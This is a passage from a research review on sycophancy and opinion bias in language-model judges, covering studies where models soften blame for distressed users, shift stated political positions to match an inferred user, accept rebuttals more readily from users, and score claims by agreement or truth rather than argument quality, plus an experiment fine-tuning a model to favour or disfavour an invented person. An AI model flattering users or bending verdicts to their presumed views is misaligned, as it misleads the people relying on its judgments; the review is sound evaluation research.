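| GPT-5 | 143 posts | 58 (40.6%) | 2 of 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 188 posts | 52 (27.7%) | 0 of 12 |

Chance variation explains little of this. The verdict from a single evaluative prompt matched the majority verdict about 94% of the time for Llama and 97% for Claude.

However, a reply counts as "not wrong" if it assigns no blame, so a model that sympathises and changes the subject gets the same label as one that tells the user they behaved well. Also, only one of the two prompts requests an evaluation, so they differ in more than whose story it is. People who hear a friend's story may not give their verdict until the friend asks for it. Li and colleagues could have checked for this by having the user write "Please evaluate my actions".

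The same researchers ran a similar test, closer to judging arguments, on 400 posts from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion, a forum for opinions that the poster expects others to reject. When Llama had independently disagreed with an opinion, its reply to the user agreed with part of it in 46.8% of cases. When it had independently agreed with part of an opinion and criticised the rest, its reply endorsed the opinion without criticism in 39.5% of cases. Claude's figures were 17.6% and 14.4%. GPT-5 took no stance in 23.5% of the cases where it had partly agreed and 17.6% of those where it had disagreed. Models rarely or never moved from disagreement to full agreement.

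Li's team also told the models about the user's mood. The user's message is the post alone in both conditions, so this comparison avoids the problem of the missing request. On r/AmItheAsshole, a system-level note that the user had been feeling lonely raised the rate of shifts from blame to no blame by 12.9 percentage points on average. Distress raised it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8. The note about loneliness gave the models no new evidence that the user had behaved well.

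When judging opinions, models mostly became noncommittal if the user was in a bad mood. When GPT-4o had independently disagreed with an opinion, it took no stance 63.2 percentage points more often if the user was angry. This is consistent with GPT-4o softening what it reported, since it withheld its criticism but did not switch to endorsing the opinion. But the independent verdict came from a separate conversation, so it doesn't show how GPT-4o would have assessed the opinion after reading the user's message. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask for a private rating while the message and the user's mood were still in the model's context.

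### Personal profiles

A model may also receive a profile of the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with random profiles covering traits such as age, education, employment and personality. GPT-4o-mini compared each model's replies with and without a profile, so a result of 50% means the profile made no difference.

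They rewrote 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole as a neutral description and a direct question about whether the user was justified. With a profile, the reply was more emotionally validating in 63.8% of comparisons and more hedged in 68.3%. It assigned more responsibility to the user in 50.3%, almost exactly the rate expected by chance, so the profiles changed how the replies were worded but did not systematically change how they assigned responsibility.

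In the replies that Li and colleagues collected, by contrast, the blame disappeared. The results likely differ partly because Kelley and Riedl's models had to answer a direct question in both conditions, which left less room to withhold a verdict. A random profile may also elicit less sympathy than a report of loneliness, and GPT-4o-mini may have missed small differences in blame.

In a debate test, models responded to a user who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with an argument on a topic such as biofuel. When the user disagreed, the reply written with a user profile was more open to the user's position in 72.6% of comparisons. Extra text alone was not enough to cause this. With Qwen3 235B, the figure was 50.0% when neutral text replaced the profile and 83.5% when the profile contained only demographic details. A user's age has no bearing on whether biofuel is sustainable. However,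 openness has the same weakness as feedback positivity, because a courteous phrase can increase it.

Kelley and Riedl therefore also had Qwen3 defend a position through ten rounds of rebuttals and recorded whether it gave up the position. Qwen3 became more likely to give it up as the rounds went on, but a profile of the opponent did not significantly change the rate. The rate rose significantly when the opponent built its rebuttals around invented personal experiences. However, those rebuttals had different content, and Qwen3 may have treated the experiences as evidence.

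Profiles can also make a model less agreeable. When users asked for personal advice, eight of the nine models were less likely to accept the user's description of the problem if the model had a profile of the user. For instance, a model might use a personality trait to suggest that the problem lies elsewhere.

### Judging a statement or a speaker

Politeness towards the user can't be the whole explanation if a judge also changes its verdict for someone other than the user. In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) asked a model to decide either whether a statement was correct or whether a speaker who made the statement in a short dialogue was correct. The right answer was the same in both conditions.

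Performance changed by an average of 9.24% across the models. When judging a speaker, GPT-4o-mini became more sycophantic, while Llama-8B-Instruct became too critical. The verdicts changed as well as their wording, but the direction depended on the model, so this isn't a general tendency to side with speakers.

Accuracy can hide such a tendency, because accepting more true statements offsets accepting more false ones. This happened with the image-reading judges that Cai and colleagues tested. *DialDefer*, a follow-up by Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, introduced a score for the direction in which verdicts change. It again found that judges gave different verdicts on identical claims when the claims were attributed to a speaker.

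These were single claims with no premises. The results show that attribution can affect a verdict, but not whether the judge examines a favoured speaker's reasons less closely.

### The same rebuttal, from a user or side by side

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested rebuttals that contained full reasoning. They collected multiple-choice questions that two models had answered differently. In the conversational condition, one model had already answered, and a user then replied with the other model's reasoning. In the judging condition, the model saw its original answer and the same rival reasoning together in one prompt and chose the more accurate.

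In about half the cases the original answer was right and the rebuttal wrong, and in the rest the reverse was true. The results therefore include acceptance rates for both right rebuttals (the true acceptance rate) and wrong ones (the false acceptance rate). The table below gives sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c), calculated from these published rates.

| Model and presentation | Right rebuttals accepted | Wrong rebuttals accepted | d' | c |
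|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, side by side | 55.6% | 25.7% | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, from a user | 80.6% | 49.6% | 0.87 | −0.43 |
| GPT-4.1, side by side | 39.7% | 13.4% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1, from a user | 49.0% | 23.5% | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o-mini, side by side | 54.5% | 35.7% | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini, from a user | 46.6% | 26.8% | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Seven of the eight models accepted more rebuttals of both kinds when a user sent them. In those seven, c fell by 0.14 to 0.94. In all eight, d' changed by less than 0.16, which is probably within sampling error. A lower threshold for accepting rebuttals would produce this pattern, but the rates alone can't rule out that the models softened their reports or that rebuttals seemed better to them when a user sent them.

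GPT-4o-mini was the exception and accepted fewer rebuttals from a user. Yet Rabbani and her co-authors singled it out as sycophantic towards speakers, so a model's behaviour on one of these tests is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

Unlike the judging condition, the conversational condition includes a user, and it also places the model's answer in the model's own turn, before the rebuttal. The follow-up was an impersonal request to assess the reasoning, with no claim that the user believed it. Some of the effect may therefore come from the order and position of the texts.

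Another comparison by Kim and Khashabi tests the effect of the user's opinion more directly. They sent the rival answer without any reasoning, either for the model to assess or as the user's assertion, "The answer should be C". On average, the models adopted the rival answer 24.1% of the time when they had to assess it and 84.5% when the user asserted it. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 16.4% to 75.7%, and acceptance of right answers from 31.7% to 92.9%. The only other difference was that the assessment prompt told the model to take its earlier analysis into account, which may have helped it keep its original answer.

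Reasons did have some effect. In the impersonal style, acceptance rose from 24.1% for an answer alone to 43.3% with half the reasoning and 56.1% with all of it. In a sample of 319 rebuttals, Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to give higher scores to reasoning that had changed the model's answer. This is modest evidence that the quality of the reasoning mattered, because Gemini is itself a language model judge.

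### When the argument does the persuading

A model can move towards an argument without favouring the user. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, asked four models how far they agreed with 62 political claims, then added an argument for or against each claim. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), Mistral's average was −0.28 with no argument, 0.79 with a supporting argument and −0.58 with an opposing one. Kaur describes such shifts as a sycophantic tendency, but the prompt introduced the text only as an argument for or against the claim, and no user endorsed it, so Mistral's answers may have shifted just because the arguments were persuasive.

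The same ambiguity affects tests in which users argue for their own views. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* tested 13 assistants on 38 topics, with a simulated user who pressed them for five turns. The assistants' final positions followed the user's at a median rate of 50% when the user demanded their opinion and 79% when the user debated the topic without asking for it. A user who favours gun rights mostly supplies arguments for them, so an assistant could end up agreeing because it heard mostly one side, without holding that side's arguments to a lower standard. To isolate the effect of the user's opinion, researchers have to keep the argument fixed and change only whether the user endorses it.

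### Why political cues work better in one direction

A user's identity can also change the positions a model states when there is no argument to assess. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions, depending on the model. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to 14–43%. When the prompt introduced the user as a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%. Relative to real voters' answers, the models' answers moved eight times as far to the right as to the left.

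Part of this imbalance may be a ceiling effect. A share of 70–77% can rise by at most 23–30 points, and the progressive introduction raised it by 10–17, roughly half of the possible increase. The conservative introduction lowered it by 28–62 points out of a possible 70–77. As fractions of the possible change, the two effects are much closer than the researchers' ratio of eight suggests, though that ratio is based on distances between answers rather than shares of questions.

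Törnberg and Schimmel considered whether training had instead given the models a fixed ideology that resists conservative cues. If so, the models furthest to the left should have moved least for a conservative user, but they moved most. Across the six models, the correlation between how far left a model started and how far it moved was 0.80. This is evidence against resistance, but a model that starts further left also has more room to move, so the correlation can't show how much of the imbalance comes from fitting answers to the user.

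Törnberg and Schimmel's main rival explanation was that models treat the introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. To test this, they had the models predict which answer the questioner wanted to hear. The models predicted the answer favoured by Democrats 75% of the time with no introduction, 87% when the questioner was introduced as a progressive and 19% when introduced as a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the models already expected a left-leaning questioner, so the progressive introduction added little information, but they accept that some instruction-following almost certainly contributes. The predictions show that models can infer what a questioner wants to hear, but not that this determines the models' own answers.

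The result matters for tests with arguments because a prompt without a stated opinion may not be a neutral baseline. If a judge already rates arguments as though the user favours school uniforms, a remark in favour of them may barely change its ratings, while a remark against them may change the ratings a lot. A researcher who tried only the first remark would find almost no bias.

### Softened reports, changed verdicts and missed faults

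Kelley and Riedl's test on r/AmItheAsshole found the clearest softened reports. The models became more validating and hedged more, but they did not systematically shift the blame. The evasive replies that Li and colleagues found are probably softened reports too, though confirming this would require a private mark. The full endorsements they found could be either flattery or a changed assessment.

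Rabbani's speaker test and the test by Kim and Khashabi both required the model to give a final answer, so they show a changed verdict. The political audit shows a change in stated positions. Requiring an answer limits how much a model can soften its wording, but the model may still choose its answer to match what the user seems to want. None of these results establishes what the model would have answered in private.

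None of the studies counts the faults that a judge names or misses in matching arguments for and against the user's view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses true and false acceptance rates to measure how well a model predicts whether a reply changed a person's mind. A flawed reply can change someone's mind, so these rates don't measure how many faults the model finds.

*BayesBench* (2026) presents the same r/AmItheAsshole cases to models piece by piece in three styles, which are neutral, self-blaming, and aggrieved and self-justifying. A separate judge then marks whether the evidence so far warrants the model's supportive behaviour towards the poster. The judge marked 60% of that behaviour as unwarranted in the neutral version, 56% in the self-blaming version and 72% in the aggrieved and self-justifying version. The neutral figure suggests that much of the unwarranted support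 is general leniency, with the aggrieved style adding 12 percentage points. But a model can notice every fault in the poster's account and still give unwarranted support, so these figures don't measure how closely it examined the account.

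## Is it the author or the opinion that is favoured?

A model that writes an essay about school uniforms will usually argue for the side it would choose if asked. When it later judges that essay, both the style and the opinion are its own. If it gives the essay a 4 and another writer's equally good essay a 2, either could explain the higher score. Roytburg and colleagues faced a version of this problem in mathematics, where they compared a judge's own wrong solution with other solutions that reached the same wrong answer. The problem is harder with arguments because they have no final answer to match.

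Stance bias alone can look like a large self-preference. Suppose a judge ignores authorship, and gives equally good arguments a 4 if it accepts the conclusion and a 2 if it doesn't. It accepts the conclusions of 90% of its own arguments and 60% of other writers'. Its own arguments then average 3.8 and the others average 3.2. A researcher who compared only the averages would wrongly attribute the 0.6-point difference to self-preference.

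### Two factors, four cells

To separate the two, a researcher has to vary both. The scores here are those of the judge just described:

| | Conclusion the judge accepts | Conclusion the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote it | 4 | 2 |
| Someone else wrote it | 4 | 2 |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of authorship, and comparing the columns shows the effect of opinion. A judge influenced only by authorship would give 4s in the top row and 2s in the bottom row. If a judge favoured only its own arguments for its own opinion, only the top left cell would be high.

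The top right cell is the awkward one. A model will write against its own view if a prompt tells it to, but it may not write equally well. One way round this is to use two judges with opposite views, P in favour of uniforms and Q against. Each writes one argument for uniforms and one against, and both rate all four texts. Let d be P's rating of a text minus Q's rating of the same text. If a is the bonus for authorship, b the bonus for an agreeable conclusion and k the amount by which P is more generous than Q in general, then

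P's argument for uniforms: d₁ = a + b + k

P's argument against: d₂ = a − b + k

Q's argument for uniforms: d₃ = −a + b + k

Q's argument against: d₄ = −a − b + k

and therefore

a = (d₁ + d₂ − d₃ − d₄) / 4

b = (d₁ − d₂ + d₃ − d₄) / 4.

The quality of each text cancels out because both judges rated it. If the bonuses differ between the judges, the formulas give their averages.

No published study appears to have used either design on arguments. Researchers have mostly varied one factor at a time, and there is much better evidence on whether opinion affects how models judge arguments than on whether authorship does.

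### A sentence and its negation

*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes some texts so short that authorship can hardly matter. One pair is "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19". Neither sentence offers any reason or evidence, and human raters gave both a 1 out of 7 for persuasiveness. A language model gave the false one a 1 and the true one a 6, and praised the true one for relying on evidence.

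The sentences belong to a larger collection of 27,756 arguments on opposing sides of 1,263 claims. Of these claims, 473 are matters of opinion, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful, such as stereotypes. All 15 models that Zahraei and colleagues tested rated the negations of false and harmful claims above the claims themselves. For the 12 models with published figures on harmful claims, the average gap ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B, with a median of about 1.8. The largest gap in any condition was 3.4 points, more than half the range of the scale.

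A general preference for denials is unlikely to explain these ratings, even though the favoured sentence in each pair contains "not", because the models also rate pairs without a "not" unequally. Gemma-2-9B gave "Black people should be allowed to own property" a 7 and the same sentence about White people a 1, with the explanation that it perpetuates racism. It is hard to believe that the model would deny White people the right to own property if asked, so the rating seems to reflect an association between the phrase and racist writing rather than an opinion. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini declined to compare the morality of atheists and Jews, but gave "Atheists are moral" a 5 and "Jews are moral" a 2.

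Zahraei's team traces such patterns to safety training data. One widely used dataset contains 42 claims of White superiority for the model to refuse and no claims of Black superiority. The match between the data and the ratings suggests that the data shaped the ratings, but confirming this would require testing a model trained on balanced data.

### Essays, debates and supplied answers

Rating a single sentence for persuasiveness is an odd task, so the researchers tried three more ordinary ones with seven models and 200 false or harmful claims. In the first, models scored well-written essays that had the same structure but different conclusions. They also scored debates in which both speakers used the same speech structure, with the order swapped as a control. Finally, they checked facts against an authoritative-looking document that supported a false claim. Four models have published figures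 for all three tasks:

| Model | Essays: change in score for a harmful conclusion | Debates: extra points for the true side | Fact-checking: rate of going by belief over the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −3.40 | 2.22 | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2.76 | 2.05 | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B | −0.76 | 0.36 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | 0.62 | 89% |

The debate figures cover harmful claims, and the fact-checking figures cover misinformation. Llama hardly penalised essays for their conclusions but almost always overrode the documents.

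The essay result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because an essay in favour of a stereotype probably needs false premises, which can fairly lower its mark. Fact-checking tests whether claims are true, so a model may be right to discount a document that contradicts everything else it has learned.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a question, a reference answer and a candidate's answer. The judge had to mark the candidate correct if the answer matched the reference, whether or not the reference was true. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong one. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they might replace Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, who is plausible, or Joyce John II, who never played football. They paired every reference with one answer that matched it and one that didn't. After the swap, a judge that always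 follows the reference scores 100%, while one that goes only by its own knowledge scores 0%, because it rejects the answer that matches the reference and accepts the one that doesn't.

With randomly chosen replacement references on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. Rejecting wrong answers that matched the reference can't fully explain Llama's score, since that mistake alone would leave it with at least 50%. Llama must also have accepted at least 27.6% of the answers that contradicted the reference. This is a clear case of a changed criterion, because Llama was judging whether answers were true when the task was to judge whether they matched the reference.

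To test whether a judge's knowledge caused the drop in accuracy, Lee and colleagues took questions the judge had answered wrongly and used its own wrong answer as the reference. The drop then almost vanished on general-knowledge questions. This is good evidence that knowledge was the cause for GPT-4o, whose accuracy had fallen 13 points on the same set of questions with plausible wrong references. The evidence is weaker for the six other judges with published figures, because plausible wrong references had lowered their accuracy by only about 1 to 6 points. Random references may lower accuracy partly because they are bizarre.

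Larger models generally did no better, and neither worked examples nor more detailed instructions solved the problem. But GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the random science swaps, and the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length scored 85.2%, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary version. This also affects how to read Zahraei's results, because most of the models with published figures there are small and don't reason at length.

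### Noticing the missing evidence

Zahraei's team also read the explanations eight models gave for scoring a bare assertion 5 or higher. In 1% of these cases, the explanation cited particular studies that the assertion didn't mention. In 11%, it appealed vaguely to experts or scientific consensus. In the other 88%, the model gave a high score even though its explanation described the assertion as lacking evidence. One model gave a 6 to the claim that you can't tell people's sexual orientation from how they look or act. Its explanation described the claim as unsupported but also as a "generally accepted truth".

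Uneven scrutiny is a poor explanation for the 88%, because a judge that had overlooked the missing evidence wouldn't have mentioned it. It better explains the other 12%, where the models found support that wasn't there. The models may have set a lower threshold for claims they agreed with, but the difference would have to be enormous to produce the scores the researchers found. Unsupported assertions that fitted a model's training scored 6 or 7, while well-crafted arguments against them scored 1 or 2. When a model also justifies the high score by saying the claim is true, the simplest reading is that it was scoring truth.

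The 88% is weak evidence of how carefully a judge checks for the faults in real arguments, because a sentence with no reasons has an obvious fault, whereas a reader can easily overlook that Hillside has no comparison group. The reasons that judges state can also mislead. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes judges whose verdicts shifted with irrelevant cues attached to a text, such as educational framing, and whose explanations seldom mentioned the cue even when the verdict changed sharply. This casts doubt on whether truth was the reason for the high scores, but much less on whether the models noticed the missing evidence, since they mentioned it.

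### Instructions, explanations and training

Zahraei's team told the model to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether it agreed, but this did not remove the gap on false and harmful claims, and neither did the three other prompts they tried. For the finished version of Tulu-3, an open model, the gap on harmful claims stayed between 2.38 and 2.48 points under all four prompts.

They also stress that telling models to judge independently made the bias worse in 35–43% of conditions, and that asking for an explanation made it worse in 40%. But an instruction with no effect would make the bias slightly worse about half the time through random variation. The figures therefore suggest that such prompts are unreliable, not that they tend to backfire.

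When OLMo-3-7B had to explain its debate verdicts, its advantage for the true side on harmful claims rose from 0.36 points to 2.86, a change too large to dismiss as noise. The explanations in these tests cited factual accuracy, although the task was to assess rhetoric. If a judge already tends to score arguments on whether they are correct, asking it to reason may just give it room to work out which side is right.

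Tulu-3's developers published the model at three stages of training, so the researchers could follow the gap as it grew:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Harmful claims | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | 2.44 | 3.29 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Answers that a program can check | 2.38 | 3.14 |

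Most of the gap is already present after the first stage, and the largest increase after that came from preference training. It would help to know how the model rates the same sentences before any of these stages. Each stage changed both the training data and the training method, so comparing the stages can't separate their effects. Zahraei and colleagues therefore can't conclude from the bias surviving all three stages that the data is to blame and not the method.

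### Training a model to admire a stranger

All the favoured sentences so far were true, or at least widely accepted, so the judges could have favoured them because true claims are more persuasive to sensible readers. To address this, the researchers invented a man called Dr Soriel Anvik and trained two versions of OLMo-3 7B on documents about him. One was trained on 1,002 documents that praised him, and the other on 836 that criticised him.

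The version trained on praise raised its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" from 1 to 6 and lowered its score for a strong argument against him from 7 to 1. The version trained on criticism raised its score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" from 1 to 7 and lowered its score for "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" from 7 to 1. The training documents must have caused these changes, because there are no facts about Anvik that could make the statements true or false.

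The average changes are much smaller than those in the examples. Training on praise raised the scores of bare positive assertions by about 1.2 points and lowered those of strong negative arguments by about 1.1. Training on criticism raised the scores of bare negative assertions by 1.3 and lowered those of positive ones by 1.7. The starting scores in the examples are also strangely inconsistent. OLMo gave a 7 to a bare claim that a man it had no information about was compassionate before the training on criticism, but a 1 to an equally bare claim that he was smart before the training on praise. If scores vary this much without any training, selecting the largest changes will also select a lot of noise, so the averages are a safer guide.

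The training was also very heavy. The researchers trained the model on the critical documents 500 times, though the effect had appeared by 100, and on the flattering ones 40 times. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own brochures would normally use far fewer passes, so the experiment shows that training can shift a judge, but not how easily this happens by accident.

The experiment rules out the possibility that the model was responding to facts about the world, but Zahraei and colleagues go too far in holding that it rules out truth-tracking entirely. A thousand documents in praise of Anvik are some evidence, and a person who had read them would also find "Anvik is smart" more believable. The model may be scoring how credible a claim is given those documents. This is still a changed criterion when the task is to judge rhetoric, and whether it is defensible is a separate question. The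 experiment does isolate the effect of opinion from that of authorship, since changing the documents changed the score of the same sentence.

It could also produce the opposing judges that the design with P and Q needs. A researcher could train one model to admire Anvik and another to dislike him, then have each write and rate arguments on both sides.

### When the writer disagrees with its own argument

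In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) report what seems to be the opposite result. They first measured the views of four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on 300 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They asked each question five times, took the most common answer, and dropped every question on which any model changed sides when the wording changed. The models then argued both sides of the remaining 145 questions in debates.

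For each writer and question, GPT-5-chat compared arguments for the side the writer believed with arguments for the other side. It was not told who had written them or what the writer believed. It rated the arguments *against* the writer's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each).

Carro and colleagues measured the writers' beliefs but not those of the judge, GPT-5-chat, and they leave open how far the judge's beliefs mattered. GPT-5-chat may well share most of the writers' beliefs, because many of the questions have an easy answer, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have. If it does, it preferred arguments for conclusions it rejected, which is the reverse of what Zahraei found. If its views differ from the writers', the result has no bearing on stance-conditioned bias.

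Even if we assume shared beliefs, the two studies needn't conflict. The arguments for the uncomfortable side may actually have been better. GPT-5-chat rated them as containing more evidence and examples, and a model defending an unpopular answer has to do more to support it. The question was also narrower, and a judge's view of whether a conclusion is true can more easily affect a rating of "persuasiveness" than a rating of clarity.

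In the debates themselves, however, debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this to mean that models are more persuasive when they argue sincerely. But Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates, and its prompt asked it to determine the *right* stance, which invites it to use its own opinion. In one debate format, Haiku judged each question 24 times, with different debaters on each side. On average, it chose the stance it favoured on a question 84.5% of the time, whereas random choices would give about 58%. Carro and colleagues infer that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial part, although some sides may just be easier to defend. If Haiku mostly shared the debaters' beliefs, sincere debaters would win more often without arguing any better.

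Neither judge in Carro's experiment rated its own text, so the experiment covers only the bottom row of the four cells. It is unclear which arguments belong in which column.

### Human experiments repeated on models

Psychologists call it *motivated reasoning* when people process information to reach a conclusion they want. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four political experiments on people. In one experiment, Americans had read arguments for and against oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill. When the materials described the parties as polarised on the issue, participants rated arguments for their own party's side as stronger.

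The models did not reproduce this. For each condition, Pate and colleagues took the difference between the ratings of the arguments for and against. They ranked the conditions by this difference and compared the models' ranking with the human one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.23 to 0.52 in the experiment on drilling and immigration, and from −0.08 to 0.18 in another on tax cuts and education, where none of the values was statistically significant.

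These results do not show that models hold both sides to the same standard. In the main tests, the researchers did not assign the models a party, so the models had little basis for the loyalty that such cues trigger in people. The experiments also did not match the arguments to each model's own leanings. The low correlations could just as well reflect poor judgement, since many of the models did not consistently rate strong arguments above weak ones. In the experiment on tax and education, every condition contained the same arguments, yet most models' ratings of them varied considerably with the surrounding information.

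Pate and colleagues also compared each model's opinion of a policy with its own ratings of the arguments. The two correlated closely in people, with a tau of 0.90 for tax and education, but less closely in the models, which ranged from 0.19 to 0.66. The researchers treat this as inconsistency in the models. But a weaker link isn't necessarily worse, because a close one may arise either from good arguments changing people's opinions or from people's opinions affecting how they rate the arguments. Many models declined to answer so often that only three of the ten gave enough responses in all four experiments.

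### The same text under another name

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale kept the text fixed and changed only its stated source. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote fifty statements on each of 24 controversial topics, 4,800 in total. The same models then evaluated the texts, sometimes with no source and sometimes with a false one, such as "a person from France" or another language model. They made 192,000 assessments, according to the University of Zurich news release *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*.

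When no source was given, agreement between the models' evaluations exceeded 90% across all topics, so it may be hard to find existing models that are opposed in the way P and Q are. When the label named a person from China, agreement with the text fell in all four models, including the Chinese one. UZH cites falls of up to 75% for DeepSeek on geopolitical topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty. The typical fall must be far smaller, because Germani and Spitale plot the overall averages for labels naming human authors on a scale that runs only from 0.8 to 1.

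Most of the models also agreed slightly less with a text when it was labelled as written by another AI. This does not support the idea that models favour a text simply because a machine wrote it, though telling a model "another AI wrote this" is different from telling it "you wrote this".

These scores measure agreement with a text, not the quality of its argument, so a judge could agree less with a statement about Taiwan and still find it equally well argued. The news release suggests that DeepSeek marked the texts down because it expected a Chinese person to hold a different view. If so, the author's name affected the scores through the opinion it implied. Telling a judge "You wrote this" may have a similar effect, since it implies that the judge probably accepts the conclusion. To measure the effect of authorship alone, a researcher would have to separate it from the implied opinion, for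 instance by adding that the judge wrote the argument for an assigned side.

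## When is it reasonable to rate an agreeable argument higher?

A reader can reasonably mark an argument down because its conclusion seems false. Background knowledge is evidence, and a surprising claim can be a good reason to trust its source less. Most people would believe a stranger who told them that the local school had a uniform, but they would start to doubt the stranger if he or she added that the uniform was a suit of armour.

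Probability theory supports this. Suppose someone asks a source whether a claim is true, and the source is reliable with probability 0.5. A reliable source says yes if the claim is true and never otherwise. An unreliable source says yes half the time, whether the claim is true or false. If p is the probability of the claim beforehand, then after the source says yes, Bayes' rule gives

P(reliable) = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.5 × 0.5) = p / (p + 0.5).

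If the source turns out to be reliable, the claim is true. If it is unreliable, its answer carries no information and the claim keeps its old probability p. Two readers with opposite expectations would therefore end up here:

| Claim's probability before | Trust in the source after | Claim's probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Both readers started with the same trust in the source, heard the same answer and made no error, yet one now trusts the source almost four times as much as the other does.

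The doubtful reader still moves towards the claim. The source says yes with probability 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.25 if it is false, so a yes triples the odds for both readers, from 1:9 to 3:9 for the doubtful reader and from 9:1 to 27:1 for the other. Their beliefs rightly affect how much they trust the source, but its answer is equally strong evidence for both.

### Scientists and unwelcome results

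Scientists also rate research higher when they agree with it. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) reports this effect in an experiment with advanced graduate students and in a survey of practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. The effect was larger for students with stronger beliefs.

The blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (ersby, 2013) describes a survey on telepathy in which Koehler sent an invented experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. Each person received a version with either careful or careless methods and either a positive or a negative result. Both groups rated the experiment higher when its result was the one they expected. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, though the difference was not statistically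 significant by the usual standard.

The calculation above predicts a larger effect for stronger beliefs. Two readers who give a claim probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would differ by only 0.10 in their trust in the source, compared with 0.48 for readers at 0.9 and 0.1. But people protecting a cherished belief would probably also be harshest when the belief was strongest, so Koehler's result fits either explanation.

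Whether the scientists' ratings were reasonable also depends on what they were rating. A surprising result is a reason to suspect that the experimenters made an unreported mistake. It is a much weaker reason to criticise the reported methods, such as how the experimenters kept the sender and receiver apart, because readers can assess those directly.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common experimental designs for studying political bias. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but switch its result. In the other, they attribute the same information to different political parties. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that both changes affect more than people's motivation to reach a particular conclusion. For example, a result that a person's party dislikes usually also conflicts with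 what that person already believes about the issue.

Tests of language models have the same problem. Reversing the conclusion of the Hillside argument is like switching a result, and adding that the user supports uniforms is like adding a party's endorsement. A judge trained on good studies of school uniforms might rate one version's figures as less credible because of those studies alone.

In a second paper, *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), the same researchers measured what people believed before and after seeing evidence of known strength. They asked 501 Americans how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each answer, the participant saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew to be correct two times out of three. They later rated all the statements again. Someone who began at 60% and saw TRUE should have moved to

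(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 75%.

A politically biased person would overshoot the correct figure when the news favoured their party, or undershoot it when the news was unwelcome.

People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking changed their views more than low scorers after welcome news and less after unwelcome news. They were closer to the correct figure in both cases, because the low scorers had reacted too little to welcome news and too much to unwelcome news. Without the correct figures, the high scorers would have looked more biased, and the results would have seemed to support some researchers' belief that good analytic thinkers use the skill to defend their side.

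A low rating doesn't show that someone has resisted the evidence, either. Tappin and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which Ziva Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research lower than other people did, but they still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially. The doubtful reader in the table did much the same.

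This is less reassuring when the judge is a language model. Psychologists who study polarisation care mainly about what people end up believing, whereas the user of a judge usually receives only the rating. The experiment with TRUE and FALSE also cannot test for uneven scrutiny, because a single word contains no reasoning to check for faults.

### Looking harder at the other side

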